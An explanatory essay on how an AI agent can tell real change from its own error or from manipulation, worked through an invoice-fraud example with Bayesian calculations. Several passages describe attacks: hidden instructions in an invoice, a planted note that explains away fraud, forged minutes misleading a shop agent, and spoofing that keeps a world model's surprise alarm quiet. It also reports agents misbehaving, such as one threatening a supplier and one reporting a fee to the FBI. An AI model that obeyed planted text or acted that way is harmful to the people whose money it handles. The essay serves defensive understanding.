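# How an AI agent can tell real change from its own error or from manipulation

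## Three explanations for a surprising observation

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, software trained on large amounts of text, to choose and carry out actions to complete a task. Companies let agents read email, order goods and pay bills. An agent sometimes observes something that contradicts its beliefs. The world may have changed, the agent may have been wrong all along, or someone may have planted the information to mislead it.

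Suppose an agent pays a manufacturer's invoices. An invoice arrives in the name of a supplier that the company took on a few months ago. The logo, contact person and order number match the company's files, but the bank account differs from the one on record. The supplier may have changed banks. The record may have been wrong from the start, for instance because the agent copied the number from another supplier's file when it created the entry. Or the invoice may be a forgery that directs the payment to a criminal's account.

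Forgery is a real possibility. In business email compromise, criminals pose as a business contact or take over the contact's mailbox. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, puts the 2025 losses from this fraud at $3 billion. In April 2026, a Quebec business authorized two wire transfers because criminals had impersonated its contacts and sent false payment instructions (Canadian Anti-Fraud Centre, 2026). A message from a contact's genuine address can still be fraudulent. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), from the British accountancy body ICAEW, describes an Australian construction firm that paid AU$900,000 on an invoice from its supplier's genuine email address after intruders had broken into the supplier's system and altered the account details.

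### Where an agent's beliefs come from

In the simplest agent, a model reads its task and the history so far, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, built such an agent to run a simulated vending machine business. It could send email, search the web, check its stock and cash, and write notes to three memory stores, but the model saw only the latest 30,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of its history. Other agents edit files and run code, as Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, so a false belief can lead directly to a wrong action. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, covers payment systems where no human approves each payment and nobody can reverse it once it settles.

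An agent cannot see the true state of the world. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, therefore describes it as keeping a belief state, an estimate that it updates at every turn of the loop. An agent's beliefs are whatever it would state or act on. *SoK* (2025), a review of trust in agent systems, traces them to the agent's instructions, the documents it fetches and the results its tools return. Each result is added to the text from which the agent forms its next belief, so a falsehood that enters at one step is still there at the next.

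An agent's oldest beliefs come from its model's training data, which contains little or nothing from after a date called the training cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts how the magazine Wired asked several AI services about the American capture of the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro within hours of the event in January 2026. A version of ChatGPT with a September 2024 cutoff answered that the capture had not happened.

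Developers make up for the cutoff with retrieval: fetching outside documents and placing them in the model's input before it answers. This helps only if the model actually runs a search. Two days after the raid, journalists at the Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the earlier failure lay in the decision whether to search. Even when retrieval runs, the documents it returns can contradict what the model learned in training. In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model whose 2022 training data has Boris Johnson as British prime minister, while a news page it retrieves names Keir Starmer. They argue that always trusting the page would reduce the model to a tool for searching and summarizing, and that retrieval would be pointless if the model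 always trusted its training.

Stored memory holds what the agent or its operator wrote down earlier, such as customer notes or the supplier's bank account. These records stay the same even when the facts change. Tool output, such as a bank balance or a stock count, is usually more recent, but a stock count taken at 8 a.m. can't include a noon delivery.

### Real change, own error, manipulation

A surprise is an observation that was improbable given the agent's current beliefs. *Real change* means that the agent's belief was once true but the world has since changed. *Own error* means that the agent's belief, reasoning or action was wrong from the start. *Manipulation* means that someone produced the observation to mislead or steer the agent. Attribution means dividing probability among these explanations, which are rarely equally likely.

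If the supplier changed banks in March and the agent still believes in June that the old account is current, it is more useful to count this as real change than as the agent's own error. The belief is stale, meaning once correct and now out of date, and the remedy is to update it. A belief that was never true counts as the agent's own error, because something went wrong when the agent formed it and may have gone wrong elsewhere too. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) uses nearly the same rule to sort contradictory documents. It classes a conflict as temporal if every document was true at its own time, and as misinformation if some document is factually incorrect. This rule does not separate honest mistakes from planted documents. *SHIELDA* (2025), a scheme for handling failures in agents, makes that distinction, with separate categories for facts that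 a model made up and for knowledge stores that hold corrupted data.

Logicians have long drawn a similar distinction. Friedman and Halpern's *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems, Part II* contrasts belief revision, which determines what beliefs to discard in light of new information, with belief update, which determines what changes in the world led to the observation. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024), a handbook chapter, reserves revision for cases where the agent's beliefs have changed but the world has not. Revision assumes that the statements describing the world never change their truth value. Update, in Friedman and Halpern's analysis, favors histories in which abnormal events happen as late as possible, so it always explains a surprise by a recent change. An agent that used only one of these methods would therefore assume an answer to the invoice question before examining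 the invoice.

Friedman and Halpern also show that much of the difference depends on how the belief is worded. A belief such as "the block is on the table" can become false unless it specifies a time, as in "at time 0 the block is on the table". In the borderline case, the agent can therefore date its belief ("on 3 February the supplier's account was the one on record") and check whether the dated sentence was true. If it was, the original belief is stale; if not, the agent made an error.

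A surprising observation often doesn't show which explanation is correct. *An Abductive Framework For Computing Knowledge Base Updates* gives the example of a bird, Tweety, which a reasoner believes has a broken wing until new evidence contradicts this. The wing may have healed, or it may never have been broken, and the new evidence alone is generally not enough to tell which. The invoice likewise contains an account number but no history of the old one.

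Neither method accounts for manipulation. Both assume, as Friedman and Halpern note, that the only information an observation carries is that one should believe it, and a forger exploits that assumption. In one form of attack, prompt injection, an attacker tries to redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads. *A2AS* (2025), a proposal for securing agents, describes an invoice with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant replace the supplier's bank account with the attacker's. Manipulation can also work without instructions. Qu and colleagues describe product reviews that steer a shopping agent towards a poor purchase. A false claim alone can be enough. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a vote among the AI company's staff to name an agent that would manage its experimental office shop. One employee told the shopkeeper agent that a whole part of the organization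 had backed a certain name, and the agent accepted this without evidence.

How often each explanation holds depends heavily on the setting. In *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025), annotators attributed 62 disagreements among search results to outdated information and 5 to misinformation. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a simulation in which agents manage a business, 152 of the 576 suppliers run scams. The designers chose that share, so it doesn't show how common fraud is among real suppliers, but an agent that pays bills is a far more attractive target than a list of search results.

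### Six ways to get it wrong

If the supplier has changed banks, the agent should enter the new account from the date of the change and leave the earlier payments alone, since they went to the right place. If the record was never right, the agent should correct the account, recheck its own work, trace the payments that went to the wrong account, and look at other entries it made in the same way. *EvoBelief* (2026) builds this kind of rechecking into an agent whose assumptions may not fit a new environment. When an outcome contradicts a prediction, the system proposes hypotheses about how the environment works, tests them, and keeps only those that the evidence supports. If the invoice is a forgery, the old record was right, and the agent should keep it and distrust the source, along with anything else that arrived by the same route.

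Each cause leaves room for two wrong conclusions.

| True cause | What the agent concludes | What it costs in the invoice case |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | Own error | The agent reopens earlier payments that were correct and spoils an accurate history |
| Real change | Manipulation | An honest supplier goes unpaid and faces an accusation of fraud |
| Own error | Real change | The agent enters the right account but never looks for the misdirected payments or the fault behind them |
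| Own error | Manipulation | The wrong record stays in force, and the agent accuses the party that tried to correct it |
| Manipulation | Real change | The money goes to the criminal, and so does the next payment |
| Manipulation | Own error | The money goes to the criminal, and the agent starts to doubt records that were sound |

Confusing a real change with its own error is the milder mistake, at least for this payment, because the agent ends up with the correct account either way. If manipulation is also possible, choosing the wrong explanation can send the money to the wrong recipient.

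Vending-Bench includes runs in which an agent mistook its own error for manipulation. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed that its goods had arrived because the expected delivery date had come. Restocking failed, and the agent decided to close the business. When the simulation kept charging its usual $2 daily fee, the agent wrote to the FBI to report an "automated cyber financial crime". In another run, Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its inventory once, before a delivery came in, and concluded that the supplier had taken its money and sent nothing. It wrote to the supplier every day with shorter and shorter deadlines, until it demanded $30,926.50 within one second. If it had checked the inventory again later, it would have seen that the goods had arrived. In a second Sonnet run, the agent had not understood how to stock the machine, but it blamed the location for its poor sales and began looking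 into permits for another spot.

These models date from early 2025, and agents have since become much better at running simulated businesses. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), six agents trade with one another in a simulated coffee supply chain over 90 days. The two most successful models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, sold a lot at good margins. The Vending-Bench runs illustrate the mistake but are weak evidence of how often current models make it.

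In the Maduro test, Perplexity, an AI search service, made the opposite mistake and took a real change for a falsehood. It suggested that any reports of the change came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". CJR objected that an answer like this may persuade users that someone has manipulated them.

In late 2025, Anthropic lent its shopkeeper agent to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where manipulation passed first for the agent's own error and then for a real change. According to the Journal's account, which To Vima republished, a journalist told the agent that it was breaking an invented company rule and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent accepted that it was at fault and set every price to zero. Later, a colleague produced forged minutes in which a board suspended all for-profit vending. The agent passed the news to a second AI agent that served as its chief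 executive. After some discussion, the second agent accepted the news as a genuine change of policy, and everything became free again. Anthropic said the model had fewer guardrails than the versions its customers use, and the journalists were trying hard to break it, so the episode is better evidence of what a determined person could do than of what happens in ordinary business.

### Other causes, and causes that combine

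Some surprises fit none of the three explanations. A scanner may misread a digit, or a supplier's clerk may paste the wrong account into an invoice by honest mistake. Vending-Bench adds random noise to each day's sales, so a slow day may have no particular cause. Agents can also be too quick to assume an error elsewhere. In a developer's forum post, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, Google's model attributed correct 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When the developer questioned this, the model apologized and then placed April 2025 about a year in the future. An observation may also be part of a staged test, but some models infer this too readily. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* describes a later model that treated a newsletter about real events of 2025 as fiction.

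Causes can also combine. Suppose the supplier did change banks last autumn and nobody told the agent. An attacker who knows this sends an invoice listing a third account, which the attacker controls. The agent investigates, learns that its record is out of date, and pays the attacker. It was right about the record, but that didn't show that the account on the invoice belonged to the supplier.

An attacker can also claim that something has changed when nothing has. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a task in which an agent has to flag fraudulent invoices by comparing them with a supplier list and purchase orders. The attackers leave the task unchanged but plant a note among the agent's reference files to explain away the mismatched accounts that should expose the fraud. According to the note, someone has already reviewed the mismatches on certain pages and found that they were left over from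 a bank migration, so the agent may close those findings.

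## Weighing the three explanations with probabilities

If an agent cannot tell from the invoice why the account differs, it can still estimate the probability of each explanation. To do this, it needs to know how common each cause is and how often each would produce what it observed. Neuroscientists, statisticians and control engineers have studied versions of this problem for decades, though mostly in cases without deception.

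### Measuring surprise

The usual measure, Shannon surprise, is the negative logarithm of the probability the observer assigned to the observation beforehand. With base-2 logarithms, it is measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half carries 1 bit of surprise, a one-in-a-thousand event about 10 bits, and a certain event none. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 definitions, including Shannon surprise.

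A high score doesn't mean there is anything to learn. In *Mutual Information Surprise*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dartboard on which a dart is equally likely to land anywhere. Every throw hits an improbable spot, so it counts as surprising, but someone who already knows the odds learns nothing from it. Likewise, if the new account number on the invoice could be any of a billion, the particular number adds about 30 bits of surprise but doesn't help the agent decide who put it there.

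Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, use a ratio instead. They divide the probability that the observation would have for an observer starting afresh, with only general background knowledge, by its probability under the current belief:

S = P(observation, fresh start) / P(observation, current belief)

On the dartboard the ratio is 1, so no throw counts as a surprise. Their own example is a friend who walks from her office to a coffee shop every day and has to take a detour to cross a river. One day a new bridge opens and she arrives much earlier. Suppose such an early arrival had a probability of 0.1% under the current belief, but 10% for someone who had never waited for her. The ratio is then 100.

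How much the observer should conclude from this depends on how often such changes happen. Liakoni and colleagues assume that the world changes with a fixed probability p at each step, and that the old value then tells the observer nothing about the new one. The probability that a change has just occurred is

γ = mS / (1 + mS), where m = p / (1 − p).

They prove that exact updating is a weighted average of two beliefs. The first, with weight γ, starts over from the new observation alone. The second, with the remaining weight, is the old belief updated on the new observation in the ordinary way. If changes come once in 200 steps, a ratio of 100 makes a change 33% probable. If they come once in ten steps, the same ratio makes a change 92% probable.

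Shannon surprise can be lower when the evidence of a change is stronger, as Modirshanechi and colleagues point out. Suppose two arrivals are equally improbable under the current belief, but only one would be ordinary after a fresh start. An observer who allows for changes finds that arrival more probable overall, so its Shannon surprise is lower. But it is better evidence of a change, and its ratio is higher.

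Wang and colleagues object that the ratio depends heavily on the choice of starting belief, which is often subjective, and that it scores observations one at a time. A high ratio also means only that the agent's current belief predicts badly, and the agent can't tell from it whether the belief is out of date or was never right. In the model of Liakoni and colleagues, a failed prediction can only come from change or chance, because the observer always draws the correct conclusion from past data and nobody tampers with that data.

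### Lasting changes and one-off outliers

Chance matters because some surprises are outliers, single odd observations that don't help predict what comes next. *Statistical context dictates the relationship between feedback-related EEG signals and learning* (Nassar, Bruckner and Frank, 2019) compared outliers with lasting changes in a video game. Players placed a shield on a circle to block balls from a hidden cannon at its centre. In one version, the cannon kept the same aim for a while, then switched to a random new direction. In the other, its aim drifted slowly, and occasionally a stray ball landed anywhere on the circle.

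A ball that lands far from the shield is a large surprise in both versions. In the first version, the player should move the shield to where the ball landed, since the next balls will probably land there too, but in the second the player should leave the shield roughly where it is. People did learn more from large surprises in the first version and less in the second. In a later experiment, *Fluctuations in arousal reflect latent state transitions that facilitate behavioural optimization* found the same difference for extreme errors, while moderate errors led to similar adjustments in both versions.

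Nassar and colleagues also recorded electrical activity from the players' scalps. A response called the P300 was larger after a surprising ball in both versions. A large P300 went with more learning when the cannon could swing and less when balls could stray. The P300 therefore tracked surprise, and the players needed to know which version they were playing to decide how much to learn from it.

An observer who doesn't know whether a surprise came from real change or noise can learn which from later observations. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*, distinguish volatility, which is movement in the true value, from stochasticity, which is noise in single observations. Both make outcomes harder to predict, but they leave different patterns. When the true value moves, later observations stay near the new value, so neighbouring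 observations resemble each other. When noise causes the surprise, the next observation tends to fall back toward the earlier level.

In the standard formula that they start from, the Kalman filter, the observer moves its estimate a fraction α of the way towards each new observation:

α = (w + v) / (w + v + s)

Here w is the observer's current uncertainty, v the volatility and s the stochasticity, all expressed as variances. With w = 1, v = 1 and s = 2, the estimate moves halfway to the new observation. Raising v to 4 increases the fraction to 71%, while raising s to 8 and leaving v at 1 reduces it to 20%. An agent will therefore overreact to odd readings if it mistakes noise for change, and keep an outdated belief if it mistakes change for noise.

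An agent cannot always wait, and may have to judge a single mismatch. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, distinguish *expected uncertainty*, the known unreliability of a source, from *unexpected uncertainty*, the suspicion that the situation has changed. Someone who knows that weather forecasts are sometimes wrong isn't troubled by one miss, but a long run of misses suggests that something about the weather is different this year.

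Their model covers a task in which several coloured arrows point left or right and one colour predicts where a light will appear. The experimenter sometimes switches the predictive colour without warning. After a wrong prediction, the observer has to decide whether the arrow was wrong by chance or the predictive colour has changed. Yu and Dayan show that if u is the arrow's estimated error rate, the observer should assume a switch once its doubt about the colour exceeds u / (0.5 + u). This threshold is about 2% for an arrow that is wrong 1% of the time, so a single error can be enough, and about 38% for one that is wrong 30% of the time. Yu and Dayan link the two kinds of uncertainty to two chemicals in the brain, acetylcholine and norepinephrine, but an agent can use the formula even if they are wrong about the biology. By the same reasoning, a mismatch from a supplier whose paperwork has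 been flawless for years deserves more attention than one from a supplier whose invoices are often wrong.

### Why the size of a surprise does not reveal its cause

Designers of AI systems have interpreted an agent's large surprises in opposite ways. Wang and colleagues want autonomous systems to treat a surprise as an opportunity to learn. In *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025), Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues treat it as a sign of a broken sensor. Their simulated cars and robots use a world model, a component that predicts what the agent will perceive next. When some sensors' readings are far from the prediction, the agent ignores them and uses the combination of sensors that surprises it least. With only one sensor, it rejects a badly corrupted image and acts on its own prediction.

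This kept performance up under glare, blocked views and other interference. But high surprise was a good sign of a fault because the experimenters had added the interference themselves. In the tests with several sensors, they also always left at least one untouched. An agent that treated high surprise as a sign of a fault when handling invoices would reject every genuine change of bank.

Deliberate deception adds another difficulty because the deceiver can control how surprising the evidence is. In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked LeWorldModel, a world model that plans actions from camera images. In the main task, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position. They made changes to the images that were too small to see but caused the model to register the block in the wrong place. LeWorldModel has a built-in alarm that compares each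 new image with the model's prediction, and the researchers set it to go off on 5% of unaltered clips.

When the attackers altered a single frame, surprise rose to between 23 and 116 times its normal level, and the alarm caught every clip. When they altered all frames consistently, surprise rose to only 3.4 to 5.6 times its normal level, and the alarm caught 42 to 59% of the clips. The model predicts each frame from earlier ones, so a false frame is closer to its prediction when the earlier frames are false in the same way. Altering the picture of the goal caused no surprise, because the model never predicts that picture, yet success in the task fell from 87% to 32%. The attackers had full access to the part of the model that processes images, which a real attacker might lack. LeWorldModel is also far simpler than the language models behind office agents.

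Still, an invoice forger could use the same method. An invoice with a new account number would surprise the agent if it arrived without warning, but not if the forger had first sent a notice that the supplier was changing banks, and a reminder two weeks later. Low surprise shows that an observation fits what the agent already believes, which is reassuring only if those beliefs came from a different source than the observation.

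Researchers who train classifiers on continuous streams of data face the same threat. They call a lasting change in the pattern that a classifier has learned "concept drift". *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) describes attackers who insert data that looks like the start of such a change. During a real change, the attackers can also insert data that contradicts it. If a person has to label the most informative examples, the false ones use up that person's time because they seem to come from something new.

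### Three causes of one observation

Since the size of the surprise is not enough, the agent has to compare the explanations directly. The account on an invoice may differ from the record because the supplier changed banks, the record was wrong from the start, or a criminal forged the invoice. None of these causes affects the others, so before any invoice arrives, learning about one doesn't change the probability of the others. For example, a supplier's move to a new bank doesn't make it more likely that the agent once copied a number wrongly.

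The agent can use Bayes' rule to put numbers on this diagram. It multiplies the prior probability of each explanation (its probability before the observation) by the probability of the observation if that explanation is true. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose a supplier has a 0.5% chance of changing banks each month and the record is 12 months old. The chance of at least one change is then 1 − 0.995¹², or 5.8%. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance the record was never right, which the agent could estimate from its own past mistakes, and that 0.5% of such invoices are forged. In the remaining 92.7% of cases, nothing is wrong and the account numbers match.

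| | Real change | Own error | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 5.8% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Probability of a different account number | about 1 | about 1 | about 1 |
| After the different account number | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| Probability of a demand to pay today without phoning | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| After the demand | 30% | 5% | 65% |

All three causes make a mismatch almost certain, so observing a mismatch rules out the case in which none of them occurred but doesn't change their relative probabilities. Real change is still the most probable explanation because it was the most common of the three to begin with.

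The agent then reads the rest of the invoice, which demands payment today and tells the recipient not to phone. Honest suppliers seldom write this, but in this example half of all forgers do. Multiplying the priors by these probabilities gives 0.116, 0.020 and 0.250, and dividing each by their total, 0.386, gives the last row. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is under one explanation than under another. Here it is 25 for forgery against real change, which turns odds of nearly 12 to 1 for real change over forgery into about 2 to 1 for forgery.

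The mismatch and the demand are about equally surprising, at 3.8 and 4.2 bits of Shannon surprise. After the mismatch, real change is by far the most probable explanation, but the demand then makes forgery by far the most probable. The absence of such a demand in the invoice would also have been evidence, though weak, and would have lowered the probability of forgery from 7% to just under 4%.

The result depends a good deal on the priors. If the record were only three months old, a change of bank would have had less time to happen, and the mismatch alone would give 50% for real change, 33% for own error and 17% for forgery. With a 12-month-old record, the demand would raise the probability of forgery to only 27% if the forgery rate were 0.1%, but to 88% if the rate were 2%. An agent with rough priors should therefore check whether its conclusion holds across the plausible range. Even when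 the probability of forgery is 65%, there is about one chance in three that the sender is an honest supplier. A call to the supplier's known phone number could settle the matter, and whether to pay before then depends on how much harm each mistake would do.

### Explaining away

The three causes were independent before the invoice arrived, but once the agent has seen the mismatch, evidence for one cause lowers the probability of the others. Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose that, before reading the demand, the agent learns from a reliable source that the supplier did change banks. That explains the mismatch, so the probability of forgery drops from 7% back to its initial 0.5%. If the agent learns instead that the supplier has not changed banks, the probability of forgery rises to 33% and the probability of the agent's own error rises to 67%.

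A criminal can exploit this by planting a harmless explanation. The note planted in SkillSafetyBench attributed the mismatched accounts to a bank migration so that the agent would stop looking for a harmful cause. An agent should let evidence explain away a mismatch only to the extent that it has reason to trust that evidence. The calculation also assumes that forgeries happen independently of real changes. If criminals watch for suppliers that are switching banks and send forged invoices then, news of a genuine change should lower the probability of forgery much less.

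Language models mostly adjust these probabilities in the right direction. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) gave more than 20 models 11 questions about two independent causes of one effect, which 48 students had answered in an earlier study. It measured explaining away as how much less probable one cause is, given the effect, when the other cause is present than when it is absent. In the invoice example, the difference for forgery and real change would be about 33 percentage points. The students' answers differed by about 10 points, less than the logic of such problems requires, and most models showed a much larger difference. An earlier study, *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), found explaining away in 27 of 30 models.

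Two of the results are less reassuring for agents. Irrelevant sentences in the prompt weakened explaining away in many models, although asking them to reason step by step largely restored it. An office agent reads its invoices amid a great deal of irrelevant text. Most models also left less room than the students did for causes that the question didn't mention. Dettki and colleagues estimated this with a formula for the probability of the effect:

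P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)(1 − m₂)

This version applies when both causes are present. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are how reliably each cause produces the effect, and b, the leak, covers everything else that could produce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to treating the named causes as fully sufficient and the leak as zero. An agent that reasons this way about three explanations may overlook a cause outside them, such as a scanner that misread a digit. Newer models have since replaced both, and the questions described the causes and their links, whereas an agent at work has to think of the possible causes itself.

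### Dividing an error between self and world

People and animals constantly have to decide whether a failed prediction comes from themselves or from their surroundings. *Estimating the sources of motor errors for adaptation and generalization* (Berniker and Kording, 2008) begins with someone who throws a stone that doesn't travel as far as expected. The stone may be heavier than the thrower thought, or the arm may be weaker. Either way, the thrower should throw harder the next time they use the same stone and arm. The cause matters when the stone or the arm changes, because a heavy stone also needs a harder throw from the other arm, while a weak arm has to throw every object harder.

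In the same way, a change of bank affects one supplier's record, while the agent's own error may have affected others.

Berniker and Kording built a model that divides each error between body and world according to the uncertainty about each. If the stone's weight is almost certain, the model attributes most of the error to the arm. They compared the model's predictions with published experiments in which people reached for targets while a robot arm, a rotating room or an attached weight disturbed their movements. Throughout, they set the uncertainty about the world at 0.4 times the uncertainty about the body, so the model attributed more of each error to the body. In the rotating room, its predictions missed the measured movements by 3.8 mm on average, compared with 10 mm for a version that attributed errors only to the world and 16.7 mm for one that attributed them only to the body. With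 the attached weight, it missed by 16.5 mm, only slightly less than the world-only version's 17.3 mm. *Sensorimotor Recalibration Depends on Attribution of Sensory Prediction Errors to Internal Causes* supports the general idea with a pointing experiment in which people adjusted to the errors they attributed to themselves.

An agent should therefore look for the error in the information it was least sure of. If it typed the account number from a blurred scan, it should first suspect its own record. An error there is much less likely if it checked the number with the supplier at the time.

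When a model leaves out one possible cause, it attributes that cause's effects to the causes that remain. Piray and Daw showed this by disabling the part of their model that estimates noise. The model then mistook noise for change, so its learning rate rose in noisy conditions when it should have fallen. Disabling the part that estimates change produced the opposite error. They suggest that the first version resembles learning in people with anxiety and the second resembles learning in rats with damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in learning from surprise, though this medical interpretation is tentative.

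The invoice example works the same way. If the agent never considers forgery, it assigns 85% to real change and 15% to its own error after seeing the mismatch. The demand to pay today without phoning is the most suspicious sentence on the invoice, but it doesn't change these probabilities because it is equally likely under both explanations.

Engineers often make such problems easier by adding sensors. Zollicoffer and colleagues describe fault detection, isolation and recovery, in which several sensors measure the same quantity and the system compares them to find and shut off a faulty one. If one of three thermometers in a tank jumps by ten degrees and the other two don't change, the thermometer is probably broken, but if all three jump together, the tank has probably warmed up. This works only while the sensors fail independently. An intruder who can alter all three readings can make a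 cold tank look warm. Identical sensors would also suffer from the same interference, so Zollicoffer and colleagues chose different kinds for their own system.

### When more evidence does not help

Two explanations are unidentifiable from a given kind of evidence if both assign the same probability to every possible observation of that kind. The likelihood ratio is then always 1, so no amount of that evidence changes the odds between them.

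Suppose a criminal has broken into the supplier's mailbox and can copy the logo, quote the right order numbers, imitate the contact person's style and answer questions by email. If a real change would produce the same messages, ten more emails leave the odds between real change and forgery at nearly 12 to 1, the same as after the mismatch. The agent may become more confident without good reason as the friendly replies accumulate.

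A related mistake is to count evidence from one source several times. Suppose a message from the supplier's address is three times as likely if the change is real as if the invoice is forged. An agent that receives five messages and treats them as independent will multiply the odds by 3 for each one, or by 243 in total. But anyone who can send one message from that mailbox can send five, so the last four add little evidence.

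Control engineers have proved such limits for power grids and water networks, where attackers may tamper with the equipment or its sensors. *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (2011) shows that an attack can stay hidden if some normal state of the network would have produced the same measurements. Likewise, two different attacks are indistinguishable if they produce identical measurements. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) represents genuine failures and deliberate attacks by the same unknown disturbance in its equations, so the measurements can reveal the disturbance without showing whether anyone intended it.

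Their results also show that a monitor is easy to fool if it checks only whether the readings at one moment fit together. Knowing how the system behaves over time makes it much harder to fool, because the false readings then have to follow a physically possible course. Sending test signals into the system gives no further protection against the attacker they assume, who knows the whole system and its state at every moment. But real attackers usually know less, and a test signal can expose one who merely replays old sensor recordings, because the recordings don't contain that signal.

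Real change and the agent's own error can be just as hard to separate. In the invoice example, the ratio of their probabilities is 5.8 to 1 both before the invoice arrives and after the two observations, because each observation is equally probable under either explanation. The agent needs evidence that is more probable under one than the other, such as the supplier's receipts for earlier payments to the old account, which would show whether the record was ever correct.

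Unlike the other two causes, manipulation can adapt to the agent, so its likelihoods can change. A forger who notices that agents distrust demands to pay today can leave them out. If only one forger in ten still made such a demand, seeing one would raise the probability of forgery to 27%, down from 65%, and not seeing one would barely change the probability. The most durable evidence comes through an independent channel, meaning a source not controlled by whoever produced the surprising observation. For example, someone who has broken into the supplier's mailbox usually can't answer the supplier's phone.

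## Checking the date and the age of the agent's own knowledge

In the invoice example, the probability that the supplier had changed banks depended on the age of the agent's record. An agent that is wrong about the date will misjudge such probabilities and may mistake true reports of recent events for errors or forgeries.

### Why a model takes its cutoff for the present

A language model has no internal clock. It learns to predict text that people wrote before its training cutoff, and a 2024 article about "the current prime minister" includes no warning that someone may rely on it in 2026. Unless the model's input includes a date, it tends to give an answer that would have been right when its training data ended.

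Models often place their own cutoff too early. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) compared the cutoffs that models report with those that developers publish. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, while OpenAI states July 2024. xAI's Grok-4 was off by about a year. One likely reason is that people keep writing about a period for years after it ends, so training data contains less about the last months before a cutoff.

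The developer's date can also be misleading. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) introduced the *effective cutoff*, the date of the version of a source that a model's knowledge matches best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages from 2016 to 2023 and measured how well various models predicted each version. The training data of one model, RedPajama, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model predicted the 2019 versions best. Cheng and colleagues found two causes. New crawls of the web pick up a lot of old text, and the software that removes duplicates misses copies that differ slightly, so old versions of a page can outnumber the newest one.

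Later studies asked models about dated events. Pęzik and colleagues asked models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the event dates after which the answers suddenly got worse. For GPT-OSS-120B, that date was September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 had two such dates, February 2023 and December 2024, and it declined to answer nearly half of the questions about the period between them.

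The effective cutoff also depends on the subject. Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023, and its answers about news were partly accurate until September of that year. But *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that its knowledge of monthly US financial figures ended in mid-2021. GPT-5's knowledge of the same figures lasted until its stated cutoff. The stated date can even be too early. *Re-Search* (2026) cites an audit that puts the effective cutoff of DeepSeek-V4-Flash at July 2025, about two months after the date in DeepSeek's own summary.

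An agent should use the stated cutoff to estimate today's date, because release dates are usually counted from it. To judge how old a particular belief is, it should use the effective cutoff for that subject, if anyone has measured it.

### Estimating today's date

If the agent has a clock that it can trust, it should read it. Otherwise it can estimate the date:

today ≈ training cutoff + release delay + time in service

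The release delay is the time between a model's cutoff and its release, and the time in service is how long the model has been in use since then. Pęzik and colleagues list a release date and a single stated cutoff for 22 models. The release delays for these models range from 1 to 14 months, with a median between 7 and 8 months.

Suppose an agent runs on Claude Fable 5, whose training data ends in January 2026. The four older Claude models in that list came out 4 to 7 months after their cutoffs, so the agent might assume 5 months, which gives June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the model did come out that month, and the company won't retire it before June 2027. The agent could be running at any point in those 12 months, so it adds half of them to June 2026 and estimates that the date is December 2026.

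The plausible range extends from June 2026 to June 2027, and further if the model stays in service longer, as some do. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists Fable 5 alongside Claude Opus 3, whose data ends in August 2023. Opus 3's knowledge was already 34 months old when Fable 5 came out.

Although this estimate is rough, today's date must be later than the cutoff, because nobody can use a model until its training data has been collected, and in practice months pass before release. An agent should therefore expect to come across unfamiliar years, products and office-holders.

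### How fast the fact changes

Once the agent knows roughly how much time has passed, it can ask how often this kind of fact changes. If changes come at a constant average rate, the probability that a fact has not changed is

P(no change) = exp(−ht)

where h is the number of changes per year and t is the number of years since the fact was last known to be true. The rates in this table are illustrative.

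| Fact | Changes per year (h) | No change after 11 months | No change after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A country's capital city | 0.002 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| The holder of a political office | 0.2 | 83% | 55% |
| The latest version of a program | 4 | 3% | under 0.001% |

The 5.8% chance that the supplier had changed banks within 12 months comes from the same calculation, with a rate of about 0.06 changes per year.

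If a web page names an unfamiliar capital city, the agent should suspect a mistake or a falsehood before concluding that the country has moved its government, whereas an unfamiliar software version is by far most likely to be a new release.

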